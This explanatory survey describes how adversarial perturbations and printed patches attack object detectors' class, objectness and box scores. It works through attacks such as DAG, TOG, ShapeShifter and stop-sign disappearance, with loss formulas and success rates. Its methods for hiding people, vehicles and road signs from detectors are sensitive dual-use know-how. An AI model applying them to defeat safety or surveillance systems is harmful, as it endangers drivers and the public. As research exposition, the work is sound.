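# Which components of object detectors adversarial attacks target

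## How an object detector works and how it is attacked

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image, draws a rectangular box around each one and names what the box contains. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and robots use them. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks trained on photographs in which people drew and labelled the boxes by hand. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image that makes the network produce a wrong result. The change may be a perturbation, which is a faint shift in the pixels that a person would hardly notice, or an adversarial patch, which is a visible pattern confined to one area of the image or object. The detector may then miss an object (vanishing), report one that does not exist (fabrication) or give an object the wrong name (mislabelling).

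An image classifier produces one label for a whole picture, while an object detector computes several kinds of number for thousands of boxes and discards nearly all of the boxes before reporting its results. This gives an attacker many more possible targets. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, sorted 23 published attacks by the component they target. Twenty target the scores for object classes, and seven target a separate score for whether a box contains any object. The counts overlap because many attacks target more than one component.

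### From pixels to candidate boxes

Suppose the input is a street photograph, 640 pixels on each side, with one person in it. The first part of the detector, the backbone, turns the pixels into arrays of numbers called features. Each cell in an array describes one region of the picture. In YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of fast detectors, the features come on three grids, a fine one for small objects and coarser ones for large objects. Ultralytics' *YOLO 아키텍처 설명*, an architecture guide from the company that maintains many YOLO versions, gives the grid spacings as 8, 16 and 32 pixels, so this photograph produces 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, or 8,400 in all. The next part, the neck, combines the grids so that predictions about small objects can use information from the wider scene. The later stages use only these features, not the original pixels.

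The last part of the network, the head, makes predictions for each cell. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) attaches three candidate boxes to every cell, which gives 25,200 candidates even for a photograph of one person. Each candidate has 85 numbers if the network was trained on the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

Four of those numbers set the box, as corrections to an anchor, which is a template box of fixed shape. The part of the detector that predicts them is called shape regression. The box's width, for example, is $b_w = p_w e^{t_w}$, where $p_w$ is the anchor's width and $t_w$ is the network's output. An output of 0 keeps the anchor's width, and an output of 0.7 roughly doubles it.

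One number is the objectness score, the estimated probability that the box holds any object. The other 80 are class confidence scores, one for each class. YOLOv3 treats each class as an independent yes-or-no question, so the same box can score high as both "woman" and "person". Many other detectors use a softmax, a formula that makes the class scores sum to one, so raising one score lowers the total of the others.

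Some detectors put another stage between the features and the class scores. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) added a region proposal network (RPN), a small network that passes over the features and estimates whether an object is present, without classifying it. The RPN considers nine anchors at each position, about 20,000 for an image of 1000 × 600 pixels, and gives each an objectness score and a rough box. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000 regions. In the paper's main tests, the 300 regions with the highest objectness scores reached the second stage, which assigns a class (or "background") and refines the box. The objectness score determines which regions reach the second stage but is not part of the final score.

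### Thresholds, overlap and duplicates

A detector now has thousands of candidates and must report a handful. YOLOv3 multiplies objectness by class confidence to get a detection score for each box, and drops every box whose score falls below a threshold. Three candidates from the street photograph will show how this goes, with invented but plausible numbers:

| Candidate box | Location | Objectness | Person score | Detection score |
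|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the person | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| B | On empty pavement | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| C | On the person, slightly to one side | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

With a threshold of 0.5, B goes. A and C both pass, although there is only one person.

Deciding that A and C are duplicates requires a measure of overlap, usually intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. If C is the same size as A but shifted sideways by one tenth of its width, the two share 0.9 of a box's area and together cover 1.1 times a box's area, so their IoU is about 0.82.

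Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicate. It keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Here it keeps A and deletes C, so the detector reports one person. NMS takes longer when more candidates reach it, which some attacks exploit.

### Which detectors have which parts

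Detectors differ in their components, and an attack on a component can work directly only on detectors that have it.

| Detector | Region proposals | Separate objectness score | Class scores | Starting point for boxes | NMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | In the proposal stage only | Classes plus background | Anchor, then proposal | On proposals and again on final boxes |
| SSD | No | No | Classes plus background | Anchor ("default box") | Yes |
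| YOLOv3 (original) | No | Yes | Independent classes | Anchor | Yes |
| YOLOv8, YOLO11 | No | No | Classes only | Grid point | Yes |
| YOLO26 | No | No | Classes only | Grid point | Optional |
| DETR | No | No | Classes plus "no object" | None; direct prediction from a query | No |

*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) dropped the proposal stage to gain speed, and processed 59 images a second against 7 for Faster R-CNN. SSD has no objectness score. Its class scores include one for "background", which should be high when a box contains no object, so these scores indicate both whether a box contains an object and what the object is.

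YOLO later dropped the objectness score too. The documentation for NVIDIA Isaac ROS, a robotics software library, describes YOLOv8's output as 8,400 candidates with 84 numbers each, four for the box and 80 for the classes, with no 85th number for objectness. Version names can mislead, because Ultralytics also distributes models called YOLOv3u and YOLOv5u that combine the old backbones with the newer head. An attack on the objectness score in the original YOLOv3 therefore has no such score to target in YOLOv3u.

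*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa et al., 2020) introduced DETR, which passes the backbone's features to a transformer, a network built on attention, in which each element draws information from all the others. The transformer also takes a fixed set of learned inputs called object queries. Each query yields one prediction, either a class with a box or "no object". Training pairs every true object with exactly one query and penalises a second box on the same object. DETR therefore needs neither anchors nor NMS.

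The newest YOLO models draw on this idea. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, gave their network two heads, a dense one that produces overlapping candidates and one that learns to output a single box per object. Whether YOLO26 uses NMS depends on the settings, though people often describe it as NMS-free. According to Ultralytics' *New Release* notes, version 8.4.142 of its software makes the dense head with NMS the default, for accuracy, and leaves the other head as an option. The updated version of Sapkota and Karkee's (2025) review, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, also covers YOLO27, in which the two larger models use DETR-style queries and the two smaller ones remain convolutional. Ultralytics lists YOLO27 as an unreleased preview.

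### How researchers measure accuracy

Most attack papers report damage as a fall in mean average precision (mAP). To compute mAP, evaluators compare the detector's boxes with hand-drawn ones, known as ground truth. A prediction is correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box reaches a chosen threshold. For each class, the evaluators go through the predictions from highest score to lowest, tracking precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision is the mean precision at evenly spaced levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes.

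Detection results are reported under two conventions for the IoU limit. The older one, from the PASCAL VOC benchmark, sets it at 0.5, while the COCO convention averages the result over ten limits from 0.5 to 0.95. On COCO images, Redmon and Farhadi's YOLOv3 scored 57.9 under the VOC convention and 33.0 under the COCO one. The gap comes from boxes that are roughly right. A box of the correct size that sits one fifth of a width to the side has an IoU of 0.67, so it counts as correct at 0.5 but fails six of the ten COCO limits. An attack that shifts boxes slightly without changing their scores can therefore look harmless under the VOC convention and serious under the COCO one. Papers also name these figures differently. Nguyen and colleagues call the figure at a single limit "AP" and keep "mAP" for the average over limits, while many papers use "mAP" for both.

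Another problem with mAP, as Redmon and Farhadi complained, is that it depends only on the order of the scores within each class. Suppose an attack lowers the scores of both boxes on the person to about 0.4. A system with a threshold of 0.5 no longer detects the person, but mAP may hardly change if the evaluators keep low-scoring boxes and no false "person" box outranks these two. A direct count is therefore also useful for vanishing attacks. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports an attack success rate, the share of objects found in the clean image that no detection covers after the attack.

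### The training loss

A detector learns by reducing a loss, a single number that measures how far its predictions are from the ground truth. For the detectors here the loss is a weighted sum of up to three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{loc}}$$

The classification term $L_{\text{class}}$ grows when a box has the wrong class scores, the objectness term $L_{\text{obj}}$ when the detector is wrong about whether a box contains an object, and the localisation term $L_{\text{loc}}$ when a box has the wrong position or size.

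The terms do not cover the same boxes. In YOLOv3, training assigns each true object to one candidate. That candidate contributes to all three terms. The others contribute to objectness alone, apart from a few near misses that training ignores. In the notation of Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, where $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness score of candidate $i$, the objectness term comes to

$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_{i\ \text{assigned}} \log \hat{C}_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i\ \text{unassigned}} \log\left(1-\hat{C}_i\right)$$

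The first sum pushes the score of each assigned box towards 1. The second pushes the scores of all other boxes towards 0, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does so.

SSD and DETR have no separate objectness term. Instead, the classification term trains them to label boxes that match no object as "background" or "no object". These boxes far outnumber the matched ones, so both designs limit their effect on the loss. In SSD, Liu and colleagues use at most three unmatched boxes for every matched one, and in DETR, Carion and colleagues divide the weight of the "no object" class by ten.

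### Changing the image instead of the network

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's internal weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image, using the same calculus. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues made the reference attack on image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Chow and colleagues apply it to detectors in the form

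$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[\, x'_t - \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\left( \nabla_{x'_t} L^{*}(x'_t, O^{*}) \right) \right]$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'_t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps. $O^{*}$ is the output the attacker wants, such as an empty list of objects. $L^{*}$ is the attack loss, which measures how far the detector's output is from $O^{*}$.

In each step, the attacker runs the altered image through the detector and computes the attack loss. The gradient $\nabla L^{*}$ gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise that loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so each pixel moves by the same small amount $\alpha$, in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ then limits each pixel's total change from its original value to at most $\epsilon$. The attacker repeats this until the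 detector gives the wanted output or the steps run out.

The limit $\epsilon$ is called the budget. In the TOG experiments it was 0.031 of the pixel range, about 8/255, so no pixel could change by more than about 8 of its 256 brightness levels. The attack took ten steps of size 0.008. A pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit on the fourth step, and the remaining steps correct pixels that moved the wrong way. Some attackers instead limit the total (Euclidean) size of the change or the number of pixels they alter. Patch attacks usually limit the patch's area and let the pixels inside take any value.

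The budget of 8/255 was ample against undefended detectors. Chow and colleagues tested YOLOv3 on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC, where its mAP on clean images was 83.43% at IoU 0.5. Their vanishing attack reduced it to 0.31%, their fabrication attack to 1.41%, and their mislabelling attack to 1.73% or 4.58%, depending on how they chose the false labels. The mAP was similarly low under all three attacks even though they made the detector fail in different ways, so a collapse in mAP alone is poor evidence of which component failed. The attack loss is a better guide to what the attacker targeted.

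### What the attacker has to know

Computing that gradient requires the detector's architecture and weights. An attack made with this access is called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and has two main options. They can send the detector many altered images and learn from its outputs, or they can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a detector they do have access to, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

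Papers vary a lot in how far an attack has to transfer. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish transfer across input resolutions, training sets, backbones and detection algorithms. They describe the last as difficult because detectors with different training may rely on different features. A paper that reports transfer between two YOLOv3 models with different backbones has shown much less than one that reports transfer from SSD to Faster R-CNN.

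The label "black-box" also needs checking. Chow and colleagues apply it to their universal perturbation, a single pattern that they add to any image, but the attack is white-box under the definition above. Adding the pattern takes about a thousandth of a second and requires no access to the detector. However, they computed it using the gradients of the same detector they then attacked, which took eight hours for one of their YOLOv3 models. The attack was also weaker than the tailored ones, leaving the main YOLOv3 model with an mAP of 14.16% on PASCAL VOC.

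### Which numbers have to move

In the street example, an attacker who wants to hide the person from the detector might target A, the box the detector reports, and lower its objectness from 0.9 to 0.5. A's detection score then falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, below the threshold, so the detector drops it. But NMS had deleted C because of A. Without A, C remains with its score of 0.64, and the detector still reports a person, in a box slightly to one side.

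The attacker therefore has to suppress every good candidate, including those that don't appear in the normal output. With person scores of 0.8, this means lowering the objectness of both A and C below 0.625. The attacker can instead lower the class scores, to below 0.56 for A and below 0.625 for C. Because the detection score is the product of objectness and class score, an attack can also lower both by smaller amounts. For A, cutting each by a little over a sixth is enough. YOLOv8 and SSD don't multiply two scores, so the attack has to achieve the whole reduction through the class score.

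The vanishing attack in TOG handles the hidden candidates through its choice of target. If $O^{*}$ is an empty list, no candidate has an object assigned to it, so the classification and localisation terms drop out of the YOLOv3 loss along with the first sum in $L_{\text{obj}}$. The remaining loss is $-\lambda \sum_i \log(1-\hat{C}_i)$, summed over all the candidates. YOLOv3 gets each $\hat{C}_i$ by passing a raw output through a logistic function, and the gradient of this loss with respect to that raw output is $\lambda\hat{C}_i$. A box with objectness 0.9 therefore has a gradient nine times as large as one with 0.1, so the attack acts strongly on A and C together and only weakly on B. For SSD, the attacker has to put the background part of the loss back in, because Liu and colleagues define the loss as zero when no box matches an object.

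A fabrication attack has to raise the detection score where there is no object. Box B sits on empty pavement with a person score of 0.6, and raising its objectness from 0.1 to 0.9 lifts its detection score from 0.06 to 0.54, enough for the detector to report a person who isn't there. Fabrication is easier than vanishing in one respect, because it succeeds if a single box passes the threshold, whatever the neighbouring boxes score. TOG, from Chow's group, reverses the sign of the whole loss, which drives the detector away from its original output in every respect. The group's later paper reverses only the objectness term for the empty list, which raises objectness everywhere.

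An attack can spoil a detection by changing box coordinates without changing any scores. Suppose A initially fits the person exactly. If it keeps its score of 0.72 but moves sideways by more than a third of its width, its IoU with the person drops below 0.5. An evaluator then counts A as a false detection and, unless C or another box matches the person, counts the person as missed.

A mislabelling attack changes an object's predicted class but leaves its box and objectness score unchanged. To make the detector label the person a dog, the attacker sets $O^{*}$ to the detector's own output with the label changed and minimises the full loss, whose localisation and objectness terms keep the box in place. YOLOv3 scores each class independently, so the attack must raise A's dog score above 0.56 and lower its person score below 0.56. If the attack relabels only A, its duplicate C is still a person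 at 0.64. NMS compares boxes only within a class, so it keeps both, and the detector reports a dog and a person in the same place.

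## Class confidence scores

For every candidate box, the detector's head computes one raw score per class, a number that can be positive or negative, and then converts the raw scores into probabilities. YOLOv3 and its successors apply the logistic function to each score. Faster R-CNN, SSD and DETR use the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the raw score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all the classes plus "background" or "no object".

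Class scores are the most common target partly because nearly every detector has them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that class confidence takes over the role of the objectness score in detectors that lack one. In these detectors, an attacker can use class confidence to hide or invent objects as well as to mislabel them. Attackers could also borrow from earlier work on image classifiers. A detector labels each box much as a classifier labels a whole image, so a loss written for classifiers works on a detector once the attacker sums it over the boxes.

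*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes many real detectors as black boxes that reveal only their confidence scores. It presents PatchBandit, an attack that uses those scores to choose a patch's position, texture and size.

### Renaming an object or hiding it

Suppose a softmax detector has a candidate box on a car, with raw scores of 6 for "car", 4 for "truck" and 2 for background. An attacker can raise a wrong class, raise the background or lower the correct class. With a threshold of 0.5, these invented numbers give:

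| Change to the raw scores | Car | Truck | Background | What the detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Car |
| Truck raised from 4 to 8 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.00 | Truck |
| Background raised from 2 to 8 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 | Nothing |
| Car lowered from 6 to 2 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | Truck |

Raising the background score hides the car because it lowers the probability of every object class. Lowering only the car score does not hide it, because the softmax redistributes the lost probability, mostly to "truck", even though the attacker has not changed the raw truck score. YOLO models have no background entry, so a vanishing attack on them has to lower the score of every class that might pass the threshold.

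Many attacks work on the raw scores rather than the probabilities, because the probability flattens out as it nears 1 and the raw score does not. For both softmax and sigmoid, the slope of the probability $p_c$ with respect to the raw score $z_c$ is $p_c(1-p_c)$. For a box with a probability of 0.999, the slope is about 0.001, so an attacker who tries to lower the probability directly gets almost no gradient from the boxes that most need changing.

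### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) presented Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), one of the first attacks designed for detectors, in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They attacked Faster R-CNN, whose second stage classifies each region proposal separately. DAG is meant to make all of those classifications wrong with one perturbation.

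1. **Choose the proposals.** The attacker keeps each proposal that overlaps a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and has a score above 0.1 for that object's class. This class is the proposal's correct label, $l_n$.
2. **Assign wrong labels.** For each image, the attacker shuffles the class names at random. Every proposal on a dog might get the label "train", for instance. The wrong label is $l'_n$.
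3. **Add up the score differences.** Writing $f_c(X,t_n)$ for the raw score of class $c$ on proposal $t_n$ of image $X$, the attack loss is

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_{l_n}(X,t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X,t_n)\right]$$

4. **Follow the gradient.** The attacker changes the pixels in the direction that lowers $L$, scaling the step so that the most-changed pixel moves by half a brightness level.
5. **Drop the proposals already fooled.** The attacker classifies the proposals again and leaves out of the next sum any whose top class is no longer the correct one. The process stops when none remain, or after 150 steps.

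A proposal with raw scores of 6 for "dog" and 1 for "train" adds 5 to the loss. Its contribution reaches zero when the two scores tie and turns negative once "train" is ahead. The contribution can keep falling without limit, so if the attack didn't drop misclassified proposals, it could go on pushing them while others stay correct. Xie and colleagues justify dropping them on more practical grounds, saying it saves a lot of computation. A dropped proposal returns to the sum if a later step makes its label correct again.

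DAG pushes each proposal towards an assigned wrong label, but the proposal may end up with a different wrong label, because DAG drops it from the sum as soon as *any* wrong class scores highest. This may explain why Nguyen and colleagues list DAG as targeted mislabelling while Chow and colleagues call it untargeted. Unlike the mislabelling attack in TOG, DAG has no loss term that keeps the boxes in place.

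Choosing which proposals to attack was the difficult part, because the region proposal network also runs on the altered image. It may propose new boxes that the attacker never considered and that the second stage still classifies correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the IoU limit of the proposal network's NMS step from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the perturbation, which kept about 3,000 proposals per image instead of about 300. With so many boxes, almost any new proposal lies within a few pixels of one that the attack has already caused to be misclassified, and it tends to be misclassified too. The attack grew stronger as the number of proposals rose, but it also needed more steps.

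On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, DAG reduced the mAP (at IoU 0.5) of a Faster R-CNN with the VGG-16 backbone from 69.14% to 5.92%. It reduced the mAP of a version trained on more images from 72.07% to 3.36%. As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which kept its size but destroyed its pattern. The first detector's mAP was still 68.68%, so the damage came from the pattern of the perturbations rather than their size.

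Chow and colleagues tested DAG on their own Faster R-CNN three years later. It lowered mAP from 67.37% to 3.56% and took 8 seconds per image, while the untargeted version of TOG lowered mAP to 2.64% in 1.7 seconds. But DAG's perturbations were much fainter and left about half of the pixel values unchanged, whereas TOG altered nearly all of them.

DAG's effect also depended heavily on the exact detector. A perturbation that Xie and colleagues computed on a Faster R-CNN with a smaller backbone, ZFNet, lowered the VGG-16 version only from 69.14% to 66.01%. The sum of one perturbation from each backbone lowered R-FCN, a different two-stage detector, from 78.06% to 67.25%, while either perturbation alone left it above 72%. In Chow's tests, DAG images made on Faster R-CNN barely affected YOLOv3, whose mAP fell from 83.43% to 81.21%. Shrinking the images from 600 to 300 pixels a side undid most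 of the attack, and the attacked Faster R-CNN recovered to 62.89%, compared with 65.33% on clean images of that size.

### ShapeShifter: a printed sign

A perturbation that cannot survive resizing has little chance on a printed object, which a camera sees from changing distances and angles. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, took the same approach of attacking the class scores of many proposals together and made it robust enough for a printed stop sign. They too attacked Faster R-CNN with full access to its weights. In simplified notation, they looked for the sign design $x'$ that minimises

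$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\left(F(r_i),\,y'\right)\right] + c\,\lVert x'-x_o\rVert^2$$

The classification loss $L$ measures how far the detector's class scores $F(r_i)$ for proposal $r_i$ are from the wrong class $y'$, such as "person". The inner sum averages this loss over the $m$ proposals. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{x,t}$ then averages over many simulated pictures, each with a different background photograph $x$ and a random change $t$ in the sign's position, rotation and size. This technique, called Expectation over Transformation, came from research on image classifiers. The last term penalises designs that differ too much from an ordinary sign, $x_o$.

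The proposal stage discards some boxes, and gradients do not pass through this all-or-nothing step. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the stage normally in each iteration, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and computed gradients only for classifying them. They also changed only the red part of the sign, so that people could still read the white lettering.

Indoors, they photographed the printed signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and counted detections with a confidence of at least 30%. The detector labelled the most conspicuous "person" sign a person in 13 of the 15 photographs. It labelled the "sports ball" sign a sports ball in only 6, but recognised it as a stop sign in just one. Fainter versions did much worse, with the "person" design succeeding in only 2 photographs. All three conspicuous signs failed at the steepest viewing angle,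 which the simulation had not included.

The team then filmed the signs from a car driving slowly across a parking lot. An ordinary stop sign stood beside each altered one, and the detector found it in every frame. The results for the altered signs, in numbers of frames, were:

| Wrong class the attack aimed for | Total | Aimed-for class | Another wrong class | Nothing | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
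| Person | 405 | 190 | 0 | 214 | 1 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 0 | 284 | 0 |
| Any | 367 | n/a | 6 | 361 | 0 |

In one of the 161 sports-ball frames the detector also reported an apple. The attacks in the first two rows used a mislabelling loss, but in more than half the frames the detector didn't report the sign at all. This can happen when a wrong class scores higher than "stop sign" but still falls below the threshold. The indoor results also depend on the threshold. Four of the 13 "person" detections had confidences between 0.41 and 0.49. At the software's default threshold of 0.5, the detector would have reported nothing in those photographs instead of mislabelling the sign.

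The attacks transferred inconsistently to other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested seven other models on the 15 indoor photographs of each sign. One Faster R-CNN with a different backbone still detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the "person" design, while another detected it in only one. The sign designed to be mistaken for any wrong class hardly transferred, and six of the seven models recognised it in every photograph.

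### Raising the background score

Unlike DAG, which computes a new perturbation for each image, a universal attack uses the same pattern on every image. This works better for making objects vanish than for mislabelling them, because "background" is a sensible target for every box. *Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection* (Li, Zhang and Huang, 2021) introduces such an attack, called Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS).

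*Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Teli and Oh, 2021) describes an algorithm for building a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that is added to every image. For each image in a training set, the algorithm adds the current pattern, finds a further small change that suppresses the remaining detections, and updates the pattern with that change. In the original version, one part of the loss lowers the probabilities of the object classes and another raises the probability of background. *G-UAP* (Wu, Huang and Gao, 2019) earlier applied a similar idea inside the region proposal network.

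Teli and Oh removed the background part, because not all detectors have a background class. They minimised the sum, over all detections $r_n$, of the highest class probability in each:

$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_n \max_c\, p_c(r_n)$$

They also added a penalty on the size of the pattern. In their experiments on Faster R-CNN, they computed a separate pattern for each of five COCO classes and used only images in which the detector had already found the class. For cars, trucks, traffic lights and stop signs, a faint pattern made the detector fail in most images. As the permitted size of the pattern grew, people were the hardest to hide, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs.

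This ranking broadly follows the amount of training data, from 64,115 samples for "person" down to 1,734 for "stop sign", except that trucks and traffic lights are swapped. Teli and Oh did not test whether the amount of data explains the ranking. Xie's detectors became easier to fool when trained on more images, so more data does not always protect a detector.

### When another class takes over

In the earlier table, lowering the raw score for "car" changed the detector's label to "truck", and this also happens in practice. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) attached flat screens to a real car and displayed patches that changed with the camera's position. YOLOv2 failed to report a "car" in up to 90% of video frames. But it could report a bus or a truck instead, which doesn't help an attacker who wants to hide a vehicle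 from a drone or a speed camera.

Hoory and colleagues therefore changed the loss to account for how closely the new class is related to a car. When they counted a frame as a success only if the detector reported no vehicle of any kind, the success rate was at most 72%. The drop from 90% roughly indicates how much counting missing "car" labels can overstate concealment, although the two tests used different patches.

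The softmax is only part of the explanation, because a patch covers only some of the car, and the remaining wheels and windows are still evidence for "truck" and "bus". With separate logistic scores, lowering "car" does not automatically raise the other classes, but "truck" can still pass the threshold if its own score is high enough. A loss meant to make the object vanish therefore has to lower whichever class scores highest. The sum that Teli and Oh used does this, unlike a loss that contains only the "car" score, because its maximum switches to "truck" as soon as "truck" overtakes "car".

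An attack can also aim to replace the correct class with a specific wrong one. In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) designed a patch for a car's bonnet that makes YOLO label the car a bus. They had in mind a traffic system that gives buses priority at lights. During optimisation, some boxes changed to a third class or disappeared, which kept the process from converging. If the loss covers only boxes that the detector currently labels "car", a box that has changed to "truck" is no longer included in the loss and stays a truck. This is a problem for an attack that needs the label "bus", but not for DAG, which succeeds with any wrong label.

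Their solution was to select the candidate boxes, before non-maximum suppression, that overlapped the car's box in the unaltered frame, regardless of the class the detector now assigned them. They report success rates above 90% both in digital tests and with a printed patch.

Changing an object's label is not always this easy. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) tested patches meant to change the label YOLOv5 gives a snack, and their success rate did not exceed 0.18. Patches meant to make YOLOv5 detect fruit that wasn't there reached 0.48, but on a different dataset.

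### Recent YOLO models

Class scores have become a more important target since YOLO dropped the objectness score. The attack in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) perturbs images to change object confidence scores. The paper tests it on detectors including YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, and reports success rates of up to 100% in white-box tests and up to 98% in black-box tests. Both figures are best cases, so they are weak evidence of the attack's average success rate.

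Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, give more detail. They attacked YOLOv10 with patches that hide people, a kind of attack known since *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). Their loss has three weighted terms:

$$L = w_1 L_{\text{objectness}} + w_2 L_{\text{smoothness}} + w_3 L_{\text{validity}}$$

The second term keeps the patch smooth, and the third keeps its colours within the valid range. Bayer and colleagues call the first term "objectness", but YOLOv10 has no objectness score, so they used the raw "person" scores from before the logistic function. An attack with an "objectness loss" may therefore target class scores, and readers can tell only by checking how the loss is defined.

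YOLOv10 has two heads, like YOLO26. The loss includes the scores from both, so the patch does not depend on which head a user runs.

The team optimised each patch on a small set of photos of people and tested it on COCO's 2017 validation images. Each person had a 50% chance of receiving a patch half as wide as the shorter side of their bounding box. The same patch could also appear elsewhere in the image as a distraction. Average precision for "person", averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 0.59 on clean images. Plain grey squares in place of the patches reduced it to 0.52 just by covering part of the person.

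That second figure is the baseline for the adversarial patches. Bayer and colleagues repeatedly retrained the detector on their patches and then computed new patches against the retrained version. In the simplest series, which used one new patch per round, the patches lowered average precision by a further 0.10 on average and by 0.16 at most, to about 0.36. The drop is smaller than in the TOG results, where average precision fell to near zero, but the tests were very different. TOG could change every pixel of the image and computed a new perturbation each time, while the patch was a fixed pattern that covered part of some of the people.

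The patches also lowered the average precision of 21 other detectors, ranging from YOLOv9 to YOLO12, that had no adversarial training. In the same one-patch series, second-round patches damaged these detectors considerably more than first-round patches did. All 21 are YOLO models trained on COCO, so this is transfer between closely related detectors.

These experiments do not rule out class takeover. The loss lowers only the "person" scores, not those of the other 79 classes, and the evaluation covers only "person". Average precision would have fallen in the same way whether YOLOv10 missed some people or labelled them as dogs.

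## Objectness scores

The original YOLOv3 multiplies every class score by the box's objectness score, so an attacker can hide an object of any class by lowering that one score. This has made objectness a popular target for patches meant to hide people and vehicles.

### The gradient of a product

Write $C$ for a box's objectness score and $p_c$ for its score for class $c$, so that the detection score is $s_c = C\,p_c$. A small change in the image $x$ then affects the detection score in two ways:

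$$\nabla_x s_c = p_c\,\nabla_x C + C\,\nabla_x p_c$$

When an attack minimizes the product of objectness and the class score, each score scales the other's gradient. Once the attack has pushed a box's "person" score almost to zero, the gradient through objectness is also almost zero, so the loss barely pushes objectness down. The box can keep a high objectness score, and the detector may report it under another class.

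YOLOv3 computes both objectness and class scores by passing raw outputs through the logistic function. The slope of the detection score $s_c$ is $s_c(1-C)$ with respect to the raw objectness output and $s_c(1-p_c)$ with respect to the raw class output. For box A in the street photograph, with an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.8, the slopes are 0.072 and 0.144. A small cut in the raw person score therefore lowers A's detection score for person twice as much as an equal cut in raw objectness. However, the cut in raw objectness lowers the detection scores for all 80 classes. Since no class score can exceed 1, a box whose objectness is below the threshold fails for every class.

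The advantage is larger in YOLOv2, whose class scores form a probability distribution with no background entry, so lowering one score raises others. If A were a YOLOv2 box with an objectness of 0.9 and the threshold were 0.5, an attacker who changed only the class scores would have to spread the probability across classes until none had more than 0.56.

None of this shows how easily a change in the pixels moves either raw output, which is a matter for experiment.

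### Making stop signs disappear and appear

One of the first physical attacks on YOLOv2 used objectness to create objects but not to hide them. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked the detector with altered stop signs. For each image, their YOLOv2 model predicts five boxes in each of 361 grid cells, or 1,805 in all. The loss for their disappearance attack is the highest "stop sign" probability in any of these boxes:

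$$J_d = \max_{s,\,b}\; P(s, b, \text{stop sign})$$

Here $s$ is the grid cell and $b$ the box within it. Early versions failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture, because different grid cells then had to detect it. The team therefore placed and rotated the sign at random in every step of the optimisation. They printed the result either as a poster covering the whole sign or as two rectangular stickers, and filmed it while approaching from 30 feet away. These are the shares of video frames in which the detector reported no stop sign:

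| Altered sign | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Eykholt and colleagues optimised the signs only on YOLOv2, so the Faster R-CNN columns measure transfer. Those columns probably overstate the attack's success, since a sign that Faster R-CNN detected with a confidence below 0.8 counted as missed. The researchers give no frame counts for an unaltered sign, whereas ShapeShifter's tests included one. A frame also counts as a success if the detector gives the sign another label.

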